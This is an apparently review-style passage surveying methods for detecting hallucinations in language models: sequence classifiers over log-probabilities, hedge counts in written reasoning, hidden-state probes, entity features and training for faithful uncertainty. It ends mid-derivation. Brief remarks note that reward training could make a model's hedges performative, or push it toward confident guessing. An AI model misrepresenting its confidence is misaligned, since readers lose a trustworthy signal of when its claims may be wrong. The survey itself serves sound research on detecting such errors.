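Several methods from 2026 track how uncertainty changes across a text instead of averaging it. Shapiro and colleagues trained one, called HALT, on about 60,000 labelled responses. For each token, it uses the log-probabilities of the chosen token and the 19 most likely alternatives, plus five summary statistics, such as the entropy among the alternatives alone. A small recurrent network processes this series in both directions, and the classification depends on the 15% of positions where the network responds most strongly.

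Keeping the order of the tokens helped a great deal. HALT had a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over sound and faulty answers) of 0.67, compared with 0.43 for the best classifier that used only summary statistics. HALT also detects more than answer length, since its AUROC was 0.72 and length alone gave 0.56.

Most of these tests used responses written by other systems, and Llama 3.1-8B only assigned probabilities to them. In those tests, HALT's score measures how unusual another system's text is under Llama's probabilities. On Llama's own answers, HALT's AUROC was 0.90 for stand-alone questions about passages, 0.65 for conversational questions and 0.59 for news summaries. Semantic entropy did much worse than HALT on the stand-alone questions but better on the conversational ones.

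HALT is limited as a live marker because it gives one verdict on a finished response and doesn't identify the faulty claim. A version that read only forwards, as a live system would have to, scored 0.60 instead of 0.67. HALT also has to be trained separately for each model. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the detector trained on Llama to Qwen 2.5-7B, its score fell to 0.54, compared with 0.51 for random guessing in the right proportions. Training a new detector takes only minutes on one graphics processor, so this is a minor problem if the developer can get the new model's probabilities.

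*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to the written reasoning of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. It described each piece of reasoning by its average uncertainty early, midway and late, how steeply uncertainty rose or fell, and how closely that change followed a straight line. A simple classifier used these features to predict whether the final answer to a school mathematics problem would be right, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.81. Its AUROC still reached up to 0.80 when it used only the first 300 tokens. That would allow a warning before the answer appears, although solutions to such problems are often short, so 300 tokens may be most of the working in some cases.

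The results were much less stable on logic puzzles with unusual words, where two of the models had AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.55. The shape of the curve is also hard to interpret. In the abstract, Grünefeld and colleagues associate a steeper, less linear fall in uncertainty with right answers, but in the discussion they associate a steeper, more linear fall with wrong answers. It seems safer to rely on the simpler finding that uncertainty tends to be higher throughout when the answer is wrong.

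A live display would have to deal with peaks in uncertainty that don't mark errors. In one of their examples, a model misread the question "how much more likely" as asking for a ratio, and its uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the surrounding average at the sentence where it settled on that reading. But the largest peaks came at the opening of the text and at the heading "Final Answer", where nothing was wrong.

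### Hedges and length in written reasoning

Written reasoning is the nearest thing a language model has to audible hesitation. Besides varying in length, it often contains phrases such as "maybe" and "let me check". Pandey and colleagues turned these phrases into a score:

hedge-to-verify ratio = number of hedges / (number of checking phrases + 1)

If a model reasons "Perhaps it was 1961, or maybe 1958. Let me check", there are two hedges and one checking phrase, so the ratio is 2/(1 + 1) = 1. Without the check it would be 2. The ratio is meant to make a doubt count for less if the model follows it up. Because models differ in vocabulary, the method builds a separate list of phrases for each from 90 samples of its reasoning, without needing to know which answers were right.

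They tested seven models on about 800 multiple-choice questions, including graduate-level science, and got 5,455 usable responses. The second column below gives the average AUROC.

| Signal | AUROC | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reasoning | 0.70 | 1 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 10 |
| Confidence the model states as a percentage | 0.75 | 1 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.75 | 1 |
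| Length and stated confidence | 0.78 | 1 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio and stated confidence | 0.79 | 1 |

Length is the weakest signal in the table, which slightly weakens the analogy with a human pause. A model may reason at length because the problem is long or because the answer is doubtful. The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant, so counting hedges may add little once a system uses both length and stated confidence.

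The absence of hedges was more informative than their presence. A quarter of the responses contained no hedge in their reasoning, and 96.1% of those were correct. The reported figures imply that about 80% of all responses were correct, and roughly 75% of those with at least one hedge, so a hedge is only a weak reason to doubt an answer.

Pandey and colleagues examined the 54 answers marked wrong in the group without hedges and judged that only eight were real errors. They attributed the rest to faulty answer keys, mismatched formats and ambiguous questions, so they estimated the true accuracy at 99.4%. That is probably too high, because they didn't check the answers marked correct for grading mistakes.

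The rule also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no hedges in 53% of cases, compared with 0.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers saw only the providers' summaries of these commercial models' reasoning, which may have omitted some hedges. If a provider changed how it summarizes, the signal could change even if the model's knowledge stayed the same.

Hedges could also become less reliable if developers start using them as markers of uncertainty. At present, a model probably doesn't write most of the "maybes" in its reasoning to impress a reader. If training began to reward reasoning that looks confident, or suitably modest, those words would become like the typed "um", which anyone can add whether or not they are unsure. All three question sets were multiple-choice tests of reasoning, so we also don't yet know how well the method would catch an invented date.

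### Who can see the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read its full next-token distribution. For other models, developers can read only what the provider's programming interface (API) returns.

In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues could get GPT-3.5's token probabilities through OpenAI's API, and they mention that Together AI also supplied token probabilities. Shapiro and colleagues wrote in 2026 that HALT needs 20 log-probabilities per token, which matches the limits of most APIs. Their statement concerns ordinary output. Pandey and colleagues wrote in the same year that commercial reasoning APIs do not give log-probabilities for reasoning tokens. Neither paper lists access by provider and model, so a developer has to check the current documentation for the exact model, and access may change with the next version.

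An API that supplies probabilities only for the visible answer omits those for the hidden reasoning, where the model may have been uncertain. If a model settles on "Mia Sara" during its reasoning, for example, the name will have a probability near 1 when it appears in the answer.

What a developer can build therefore depends on the access available:

| Signal | What the developer needs | Earliest time for a marker |
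|---|---|---|
| Entropy at the first token of a claim | Probabilities of the leading candidates | As the token appears |
| Series of log-probabilities (HALT) | 20 log-probabilities per token and labelled answers for training | After the answer |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, from about ten answers | After the extra answers |
| Hedges or length | The written reasoning or a summary of it | As the answer begins |
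| Labelling by an outside model (Itkin) | The finished text and its source document | After the answer |

A developer without access to a model's probabilities can use an open model to compute probabilities for the finished text, as Shapiro and colleagues did with responses from other systems. This may catch claims that any model would rate as improbable. It can't show that the original model was guessing, because the open model's probabilities reflect its own training, which may have covered the subject well or poorly.

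## Reading uncertainty from inside the model

A model's hidden states contain far more information than the 20 or so log-probabilities per token that an API may return. Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each of its 32 layers, or about 131,000 numbers in total. Some of these numbers might differ between a remembered date and an invented one even when the output probabilities are similar, as they often are after post-training. Researchers use probes to look for such differences.

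### How to build a linear probe

A linear probe is the simplest kind. It multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Building one takes five steps:

1. Ask the model several thousand questions and save its answers.
2. Compare each answer with a reference, and label it 1 if it is false and 0 if it is true.
3. Choose a layer and a token position, such as the last token of the answer, and save the hidden state *h* from there.
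4. Find the weights *w* and the constant *b* that bring *p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*) as close as possible to the labels. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
5. Test the probe on answers that played no part in the fitting.

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 1.2, −0.5 and 2.0, and the fitted probe had weights of 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6 and a constant of −0.5. The weighted sum plus the constant is 0.96 − 0.5 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 1.16, and σ(1.16) is 0.76, so the probe estimates a 76% chance that the answer is false.

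The usual measure of closeness in step 4 is cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of −ln *p* if the answer is false and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is true. For a score of *p* = 0.76, the penalty is 0.27 if the answer is false and 1.43 if it is true. The fitting changes only *w* and *b*, so the language model generates text as before.

Step 5 is essential, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit chance patterns in its training data. For example, the simplest probe in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), a small neural network that reads an average of the hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.95 on its training data and 0.74 on 5,000 new questions.

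### The tokens that carry the answer

Many early probes read the last token of the question or of the answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tried other positions on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, especially the "exact answer tokens", which would make a right answer wrong if they changed. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford".

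On trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7b-instruct had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the answer and 0.85 at the exact answer. For Llama-3-8b-instruct, the figures were 0.77, 0.81 and 0.83. The best method that used only output scores reached 0.75 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama.

The reading at the end of the question shows that there is some signal before the model writes a word. This signal probably reflects how well the model can answer that question in general. But it can't distinguish between two answers to the same question, because if the decoder draws "1961" on one run and "1958" on the next, the hidden state before both is identical.

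The last token of the exact answer gave better readings than the first. Snel and Oh found the opposite for entropy, which falls once "Harold" has narrowed the choice of surname. But the hidden state at "Finch" depends on the whole name, so it may reflect whether "Harold Finch" matches anything the model has learned.

Orgad and colleagues had a language model pick the exact answer tokens out of the finished text. A marker that works during generation has to find the doubtful words without that help.

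### Marking invented names and dates as they appear

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing to a working marker. A probe scores every token as the model writes it, and a display highlights high-scoring tokens in yellow, with deeper shades for higher scores.

The probe is designed to detect fabricated entities, including people, organisations, places, dates and citations. An entity has a clear beginning and end, so the probe can classify it as soon as the model has written it, whereas a claim is often incomplete until the sentence ends. However, many false statements contain no fabricated entity because they connect real things wrongly, as when a model credits a real bridge to a real engineer who had nothing to do with it. The probe sometimes catches such errors, but its designers do not claim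 that it does so reliably.

#### Labels from a web search

To get examples, Obeso and colleagues used LongFact, a set of 2,280 factual prompts, and wrote about ten times as many new ones on specialist topics, famous people, citations and court cases. Each prompt asked for as many specific details as possible, which gives a model many chances to invent something. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as fabricated.

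These labels contain a fair number of mistakes. A human annotator who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In another check, the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered entities. Some of the probe's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels.

#### A score for the whole entity

If "in 1961" is a fabrication, the labels mark every token in it as fabricated, although only the digits are wrong. Training the probe to give all of them high scores would teach it to distrust the word "in". The training therefore combines two penalties:

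*L* = (1 − *ω*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢ CE(*y*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + *ω* Σₛ CE(*y*ₛ, max *p*ᵢ)

CE is the cross-entropy penalty, *y* is the label and *p*ᵢ is the probe's score for token *i*. The first sum covers all tokens, with a weight *c*ᵢ of 10 for those inside entities and 1 for the rest, because most of the text lies outside entities and is easy to classify. The second sum covers the entities and uses only the highest score within each.

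Suppose a date is fabricated and the probe gives "in", "19" and "61" scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first sum adds 2.30 to the loss for "in" and 1.61 for "19". The second adds only 0.11 for the whole phrase, because one high score is enough. If the date is genuine, the 0.9 score adds 2.30 to the second sum, so the probe has to give every token in a genuine entity a low score. During training, *ω* rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and then learns to concentrate on the most informative one.

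In use, an entity's score is also the maximum over its tokens. The score isn't final until the model has generated the whole entity, so a display might colour "1961" a moment after its first digits appear.

#### Linear and LoRA probes

The linear version reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model. A stronger version also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), small additions to the weights of the earlier layers that make the hidden states easier for the probe to read. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B.

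| Test | Entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage is largest on long text, where semantic entropy is weaker because it was designed for short answers and had to be adapted. Their advantage is less consistent on short answers. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, plain entropy beat the linear probe on trivia, 0.94 to 0.92, although the LoRA probe beat both.

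LoRA adapters that change the hidden states also change what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues limit this with a penalty on the difference between the old and new next-token distributions. With a moderate penalty, the probe on the 8B model still had an AUROC of 0.89. The model kept its score on a general knowledge test, and a judging model chose its answers over the original model's 52.8% of the time, which suggests no loss of quality.

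A non-linear probe might also improve on the linear one without changing the model. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained one on the same kind of labelled text with Qwen2.5-7B. It detected 70.2% of fabricated entities at a false-alarm rate of 10%, against 68.9% for a linear probe. They also report AUROC rising from 0.90 to 0.95, but the AUROC column is identical to the accuracy column, so at least one column is probably wrong.

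#### What the flags would look like to a user

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the LoRA probe on Llama-3.3-70B caught 72% of the fabricated entities in LongFact answers, compared with 65% for the linear probe and 39% for semantic entropy. The LoRA probe is a much better flag than the earlier hypothetical one, which caught 70% of errors but also marked 30% of right answers. If 250 of 1,000 entities are wrong, about 71% of those the probe marks would be wrong, compared with 44% for the hypothetical flag. If only 50 are wrong, the shares are about 28% and 11%, so most of the marked entities in an accurate model's text would still be correct.

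Obeso and colleagues also tested stopping an answer midway. Models answered short factual questions from SimpleQA, and whenever the probe's score for any token passed a threshold, the system stopped and gave a response such as "I don't know". Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing fabrication meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers, similar to the loss in the simulation by Yona and colleagues. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical for real products.

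### Before, during or after the answer

Several successors from 2026 report high scores, but most of them judge an answer that is already complete.

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) insert a few trainable vectors into the model's input, usually at the beginning. They train these together with a linear probe and leave the model's weights fixed. The vectors work somewhat like an extra instruction, but don't correspond to any words. Adding them shifts the hidden states into a form that the probe can read more easily. When the probe read finished trivia answers, the vectors raised its AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Qwen3-32B. On medical multiple-choice questions, the 32B model went from 0.74 to 0.84, but the 0.6B model stayed near chance, at 0.52.

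They then took the reading before the model started its answer. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, this early reading beat an ordinary linear probe that had access to the finished answer. But the inserted vectors would influence the answer, so a live system that warned in advance would probably have to process the question twice, once for the probe and once for the reply.

*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) goes further in deciding which words to mark. Its probe, which has about 25 million parameters, takes the hidden states of the whole answer, finds the spans that make separate claims and gives each span an uncertainty score. In the paper's example, a model writes that Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. "Polish physicist" scores 0.08, "the Nobel Prize" 0.12 and "1901" 0.81. The date is wrong, since she won the physics prize in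 1903.

Their labels come from the model itself. For each question, it writes a main answer and 20 more at random. A judging model then decides whether each of the 20 supports a claim in the main answer, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The label is

*u* = contradicting samples / (contradicting + supporting samples)

If twelve samples support "1961", four contradict it and four don't mention the date, *u* is 4/16, or 0.25. The probe learns to predict *u* from a single answer, which is 10 to 20 times faster than taking the samples.

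The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.91 to 0.94 on five models, compared with 0.57 to 0.60 for token entropy. These figures measure how well the probe predicts whether the model would contradict itself, rather than whether the claim is false. Five people checked 2,000 claims and agreed 89% of the time with the labels split at *u* = 0.5. But 22% of the claims with high uncertainty were factually correct.

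Salehmohamed and colleagues studied a narrower task, in which Llama-2-7B answers from a passage and should decline if the passage lacks the answer. They trained probes on labels from another language model, which judged whether the passage supported each answer. On new questions, five probe designs had AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.86. The designs that compare tokens and layers did better than the simpler ones that average them. A probe added less than 7 milliseconds to about 4.3 seconds of generation. The researchers suggest that a probe could give warnings during generation, but their probes read the whole answer, and they did not test whether warnings during generation would be reliable.

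Hidden states can also be used to estimate uncertainty without a trained probe. *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, by Bu, Zou and colleagues, compares a token's hidden state at each layer with its state at the last. In the paper's examples, the states of a confident token settle early, while those of an uncertain one fluctuate for longer and converge slowly. The method scores each token on fluctuation and convergence, then combines the token scores into one for the answer. For Qwen-7B, the AUROC on four sets of questions was 0.72 to 0.78, about 3 to 6 points above semantic entropy. These results are modest next to those of the trained probes, but the method doesn't require thousands of labelled answers.

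| Detector | When it gives a reading | Where its training labels came from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA entity probe (Obeso and colleagues) | At each token, during writing | Web search | 0.87–0.91 on long text |
| Prompt embeddings (Mrykhin and Malykh) | Before or after the answer | Reference answers | 0.52–0.88 after the answer |
| Claim spans (Zhang and colleagues) | After the answer | The model's own samples | 0.91–0.94 |
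| Passage-based probes (Salehmohamed and colleagues) | After the answer | A judging model with the passage | 0.74–0.86 |
| Movement across layers (Bu and colleagues) | After the answer | None needed | 0.72–0.78 for Qwen-7B |

The last column is not a ranking, because each detector faced different questions and a different definition of an error.

### Features for known and unknown names

Unlike a probe, which is trained to predict labels chosen in advance, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state by combining a few directions from a large collection. Researchers then examine which texts activate each direction and try to work out what it represents.

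Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Do I Know This Entity?* to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises a name. One might become active for an athlete or film the model can't recall any facts about.

Ferrando and colleagues then intervened on these directions, which changed whether the chat model refused to answer, even though the autoencoders came from a base model. They suggest that post-training made use of a mechanism the base model already had. They also found part of how this mechanism works. When a model answers a question about an athlete, certain attention heads (units that each carry out one attention operation) normally move facts about the athlete from the name to the last token, where the model predicts its reply. The interventions disrupted this transfer.

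According to a summary by Obeso and colleagues, a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic also found features for known and unknown entities that help determine whether the model attempts an answer or abstains.

Here, a model's readiness to answer depends partly on whether it recognises the subject. This bears on the dispute about bullshitting, because Hicks and colleagues saw little reason to think that a chatbot's outputs are connected to any internal representation. The intervention is also evidence that the model uses the information in its hidden state, whereas a probe's AUROC can show only that the information is present.

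A marker could use these features early, since the name of the bridge is already in the question. But a model can recognise a name without being able to recall a particular fact about it. A model trained on a lot of text about the Golden Gate Bridge may not have learned how many rivets it contains, and might invent a number even though it recognises the name. So a known-entity signal should be most reliable when the subject itself is obscure, and least reliable when the question asks for an obscure detail of a famous subject.

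### Does a probe read knowledge, topic or rarity?

A probe could separate many right answers from wrong ones without detecting anything about what the model has learned. If a model invents citations much more often than place names, for example, a probe that only recognised citations would rate many fabrications as more likely to be false than many facts. Obeso and colleagues pool all kinds of entity in their main AUROC figures, so such differences may account for some of the 0.90.

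Rarity is a similar problem, because models get more dates wrong for obscure bridges than for famous ones. The labelling could strengthen this association, because a correct but obscure date counts as fabricated if the web search finds too little about it, which trains the probe to flag obscure dates. A marker that highlighted every obscure date would catch many errors, but it wouldn't help a local historian, who already knows the bridge is obscure, work out which of its dates are wrong.

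Tests across models give mixed evidence on whether probes read a model's own uncertainty. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on each of five models, then ran each probe and its model over text from the other four models. The AUROC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. A probe on Llama can't measure whether Mistral was guessing, so most of the information it uses must be available from the text and from how Llama processes it.

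That reaction could still involve knowledge, if Llama has learned the correct date and "1961" conflicts with it. Two patterns fit this explanation. Probes on larger models, which have usually learned more facts, were better detectors. Errors in larger models' text were also harder for all the probes to detect, perhaps because a small detector can't recognise correct facts that it never learned. But the larger models also had larger adapters, which may explain part of their probes' advantage. Mrykhin and Malykh likewise found that the size of the detecting model generally mattered more than whether it had written the answer, although each detector usually did best on its own model's answers.

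Another experiment by Orgad and colleagues gives better evidence that probes detect more than topic. They had a model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose the answer most likely to be right. This improved accuracy on trivia, commonsense reasoning and mathematics, compared with always taking the model's most probable answer. All 30 answers concern the same question, so a probe that responded only to the topic or the obscurity of the subject would do no better than picking at random.

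In some groups of questions, the gain was 30 to 40 percentage points. The model had no steady preference for the right answer on these questions, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The probe may also have favoured common names over rare ones among the 30 candidates. Even so, the subject of the question can't easily explain the result.

Zhang and colleagues also report that their main results held for subjects at different levels of popularity. So probes seem to detect something beyond topic and rarity, but it isn't clear how much of a published AUROC depends on that signal. A more direct test would be whether a probe can separate the dates the model gets right from those it gets wrong when the bridges are equally obscure.

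### New subjects

A marker in a general assistant has to work on questions unlike those in its training data. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely did better than a method that used only output scores and needed no training. Transfer worked best between tasks that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that a model has several separate signals related to truth, each tied to a kind of task.

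Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of their three datasets and tested on the third. With Gemma 3 12B, a linear probe scored between 0.51 and 0.57. Their own method had reached 0.88 on familiar material, but in this test it scored only 0.63 on trivia, 0.53 on medical questions and 0.52 on school mathematics.

The entity probes of Obeso and colleagues transferred much better, with an AUROC of 0.91 on medical answers and 0.88 on mathematics they were not trained on. This is probably partly because their training data included about 25,000 answers from five models on a wide range of subjects. The form of the answers also matters. Probes trained only on short trivia answers were about 0.10 behind on long text, while probes trained only on long text were less than 0.05 behind on trivia. The medical test is also closer to the training task than it sounds, because the probes still have to find invented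 entities in long answers.

The mathematics result is more surprising, since the solutions contain no entities. Length may explain part of the result, though not all of it. A solution's score is the highest score of any token in it, so a long solution has more chances of a high score, and long solutions may go with hard problems that the model gets wrong. This is a reason not to treat 0.88 as proof of a general error detector.

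### Errors that the model repeats

Confident errors are also hard to detect with probes. Orgad and colleagues sorted trivia questions by the pattern of answers the model gave in 30 attempts, then trained probes to recognise each pattern from a single answer. The AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The hidden states behind these repeated errors apparently look much like those behind other answers, including correct ones. The lower scores are still above chance, so some trace of the error may remain, but it would make a very unreliable marker.

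The choice of labels can make this worse. A web search can show that a date is false however often the model repeats it, which at least gives the probe a chance to learn from the example. But if the labels come from the model's own samples and all 20 agree on a wrong year, *u* is 0, and training teaches the probe to treat the year as certain. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Even in the group of claims that the samples contradicted least, annotators judged 5.8% to be false.

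Annotators judged 186 of 1,000 claims wrong. Discarding the 200 claims that the probe rated most uncertain left about 84 errors among 800 claims, so roughly half of the discarded claims were wrong. Discarding 600 left about 25 errors among 400, but also removed more than half of the correct claims. A reader who treats unmarked text as safe would still meet the remaining errors.

### Who can run a probe

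A probe needs the model's hidden states, so customers of a commercial model can't use a probe unless the company gives them access to those states. The largest model in these experiments had 70 billion parameters. None of the models tested was a leading commercial system of 2026, and the errors of those systems may be fewer and harder to detect.

Probes transfer between models, so customers who can't access a closed model's internals can partly compensate by running its text through an open model with a probe. Obeso and colleagues did this between open models, where it worked far better than methods based on output probabilities. But it requires an extra pass over the text, and small detectors are at a disadvantage with text from large models.

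A probe normally has to be fitted again for each new model, because the hidden states differ in size and arrangement. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the five models they studied. Labelling the training text is the expensive part, but it may not need repeating. When Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on labelled text from Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was within 0.02 of the score for a probe trained on Mistral's own text.

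## Training a model to mark its own uncertainty

A probe only helps people who can read a model's hidden states. To reach every reader, developers can try to train the model to mark its uncertainty in the text, using hedges or percentages, but they first have to decide what those markers should match.

### Matching the model or matching the facts

One option is faithful uncertainty, the match between wording and intrinsic confidence that Yona and colleagues recommend. Measuring it takes two numbers for each claim: the intrinsic confidence and the decisiveness, which is the probability that a reader would give to the claim on the strength of its wording alone. In practice, another language model plays the reader. The faithfulness of a response is

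faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose the model's intrinsic confidence in the answer 1961 is 0.3. "It opened in 1961" might have a decisiveness of 0.95, which gives a faithfulness of 0.35. "It may have been 1961, but I'm really not sure" might have a decisiveness of 0.35, which gives a faithfulness of 0.95.

A model that is sure of most of its answers can get a high average faithfulness score without hedging. Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), the score for a whole model, corrects for this by grouping claims by intrinsic confidence and weighting each group equally. Leading models usually score 0.5 to 0.7, not much better than the 0.5 that Yona and colleagues assign to hedging unrelated to confidence.

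If a model's claims cover all the confidence bands, it gets a cMFG of 0.5 by always sounding certain. Other wording unrelated to its confidence can score higher. If the model worded every claim as an even bet, its wording would differ from its intrinsic confidence by 0.25 on average, giving a cMFG of 0.75. That is higher than the leading models score, but readers couldn't use the hedges to tell which claims the model was more confident in. A high cMFG is convincing only if decisiveness also rises and falls with confidence.

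A perfectly faithful model can also be wrong, because it states its confident errors without hedging. Yona and colleagues accept this limit because it makes the goal achievable. Checking whether a hedge is faithful requires only the model's own answers, so training could succeed even if nothing inside the model separates every truth from every error. The benefit to readers depends on how often the model's consistent answers are right.

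The alternative is to match hedges to the truth. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do this by editing finished answers. Their procedure estimates how confident an answer sounds, *μ*, and corrects that figure with a formula fitted to answers whose correctness is known:

*μ*′ = σ(*w* × ln(*μ*/(1 − *μ*)) + *b*)

Suppose answers that sound 90% sure are right only 69% of the time. With *w* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.3, the formula turns 0.9 into 0.69. The procedure then looks up hedges that sound about 69% sure, and a language model works them into the answer. In tests on three question sets with five models, this improved calibration by up to 58% for the kinds of question it was fitted to.

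Every answer that sounded 90% sure gets much the same correction, so a confident error ends up with the same hedge as a correct date. (Yeh and colleagues also measure "faithfulness", but they mean how little the truth would surprise a reader who believed the wording.)

### Does "probably" keep its meaning?

If a model uses "perhaps" differently from people but does so consistently, readers could still learn what the word means when that model writes it. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They used 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets that differ in subject, format and difficulty. They prompted each model to use at most one hedge per sentence, and only when it was unsure.

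For each hedge, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over all the sentences that contained it, and called this average the marker internal confidence. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences, with confidence 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the marker internal confidence of "I think" is 0.7. They also counted the absence of any hedge as a marker, and ignored markers that appeared fewer than ten times. They used seven metrics to describe how stable these averages are.

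| Metric | What it measures | Range over the 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain error | How far a marker's average misses the confidence in new sentences from the same dataset | 0.08–0.16 |
| Cross-domain error | The same for sentences from a different dataset | 0.12–0.29 |
| Variation per marker | How much one marker's average changes between datasets, relative to its size | 0.11–0.40 |
| Spread between markers | How far apart different markers are within a dataset, relative to their size | 0.08–0.29 |
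| Rank correlation | Whether markers keep the same order in different datasets | 0.32–0.90 |
| Correlation with accuracy | Whether a marker's average is higher on datasets where the model is more accurate | 0.07–0.70 |
| Correlation with cMFG | Whether it is higher on datasets where the wording is more faithful by human standards | −0.66–0.68 |

The confidence that went with a given hedge was fairly stable within a dataset but much less stable across datasets. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 within datasets to 0.26 across them. With an error of 0.26, "probably" could go with 80% confidence on one kind of question and 54% on another. Difficulty seems to be part of the reason. In seven models, the correlation between a hedge's confidence and accuracy on the dataset was above 0.6, so the same hedge tended to go with more confidence on easier datasets.

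The order of the hedges appeared more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.68 or more for 11 of the models, though much of this came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but hardly changed for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

A reader can therefore learn something from whether one of these models hedges at all, but usually not from whether it writes "possibly" or "very likely". Larger models used their hedges more consistently, but the confidence levels of different hedges were also closer together. Prompting didn't fix this. When Llama-3.1-8B was told in its prompt that it had good access to its own uncertainty, the spread between its markers fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

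### An "I don't know" token and hedged examples

*I Don't Know* (December 2024), an early proposal, avoids the vagueness of words by adding a token to the model's vocabulary that stands for a lack of knowledge. The model then trains on ordinary text with a modified objective that encourages it to shift probability to the new token when it is uncertain about the next token. Nobody has to label which facts the model knows. In the paper's example, a model that would have wrongly written "Germany" produces the new token instead. The paper reports that this behaviour carries over to answering questions.

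For the obscure bridge, the model might give the new token a probability of 0.6 and "1961" only 0.05. Software could use the 0.6 as a signal to colour the date, even if the decoder still picked a year. A likely difficulty is that the model might also learn to express ignorance where only the wording is uncertain, as after "Sweden has beautiful".

Another approach is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate examples of well-hedged answers. Yona and colleagues point out that such examples go out of date. "I'm not sure, but I think it opened in 1961" is a good example for a model that hasn't learned the date, but training on it would teach a model that knows the date to express false doubt. A fixed set of examples can't stay accurate, because knowledge differs between models and changes during training.

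In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind by Eikema and colleagues, which uses simple sentence templates for the hedges. Liu's team measured faithfulness with a revised cMFG, which corrects for models whose intrinsic confidence covers only part of the range, so their scores aren't comparable with the 0.5 to 0.7 above. Fine-tuning raised the average faithfulness score over ten datasets from 0.60 to 0.66 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.54 to 0.67 for Qwen3-8B, but Qwen's accuracy fell from 55% to 38%.

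Liu and colleagues say the method works mainly on questions like those in its training set, PopQA, which asks about entities of varying popularity. Their figures for Qwen don't fit this, because its score rose only from 0.53 to 0.57 on PopQA but by far more on several other datasets.

### Rewarding an honest percentage

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of outdated examples because the rewards depend on what the model writes at that stage of training. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, answer, discuss its own uncertainty in writing and then state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and *y* = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

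reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

The penalty, (*q* − *y*)², is the Brier score, which comes from the assessment of weather forecasts. To see why it encourages honesty, suppose the answer has a chance *p* of being right. The penalty is then (1 − *q*)² with probability *p*, and *q*² with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

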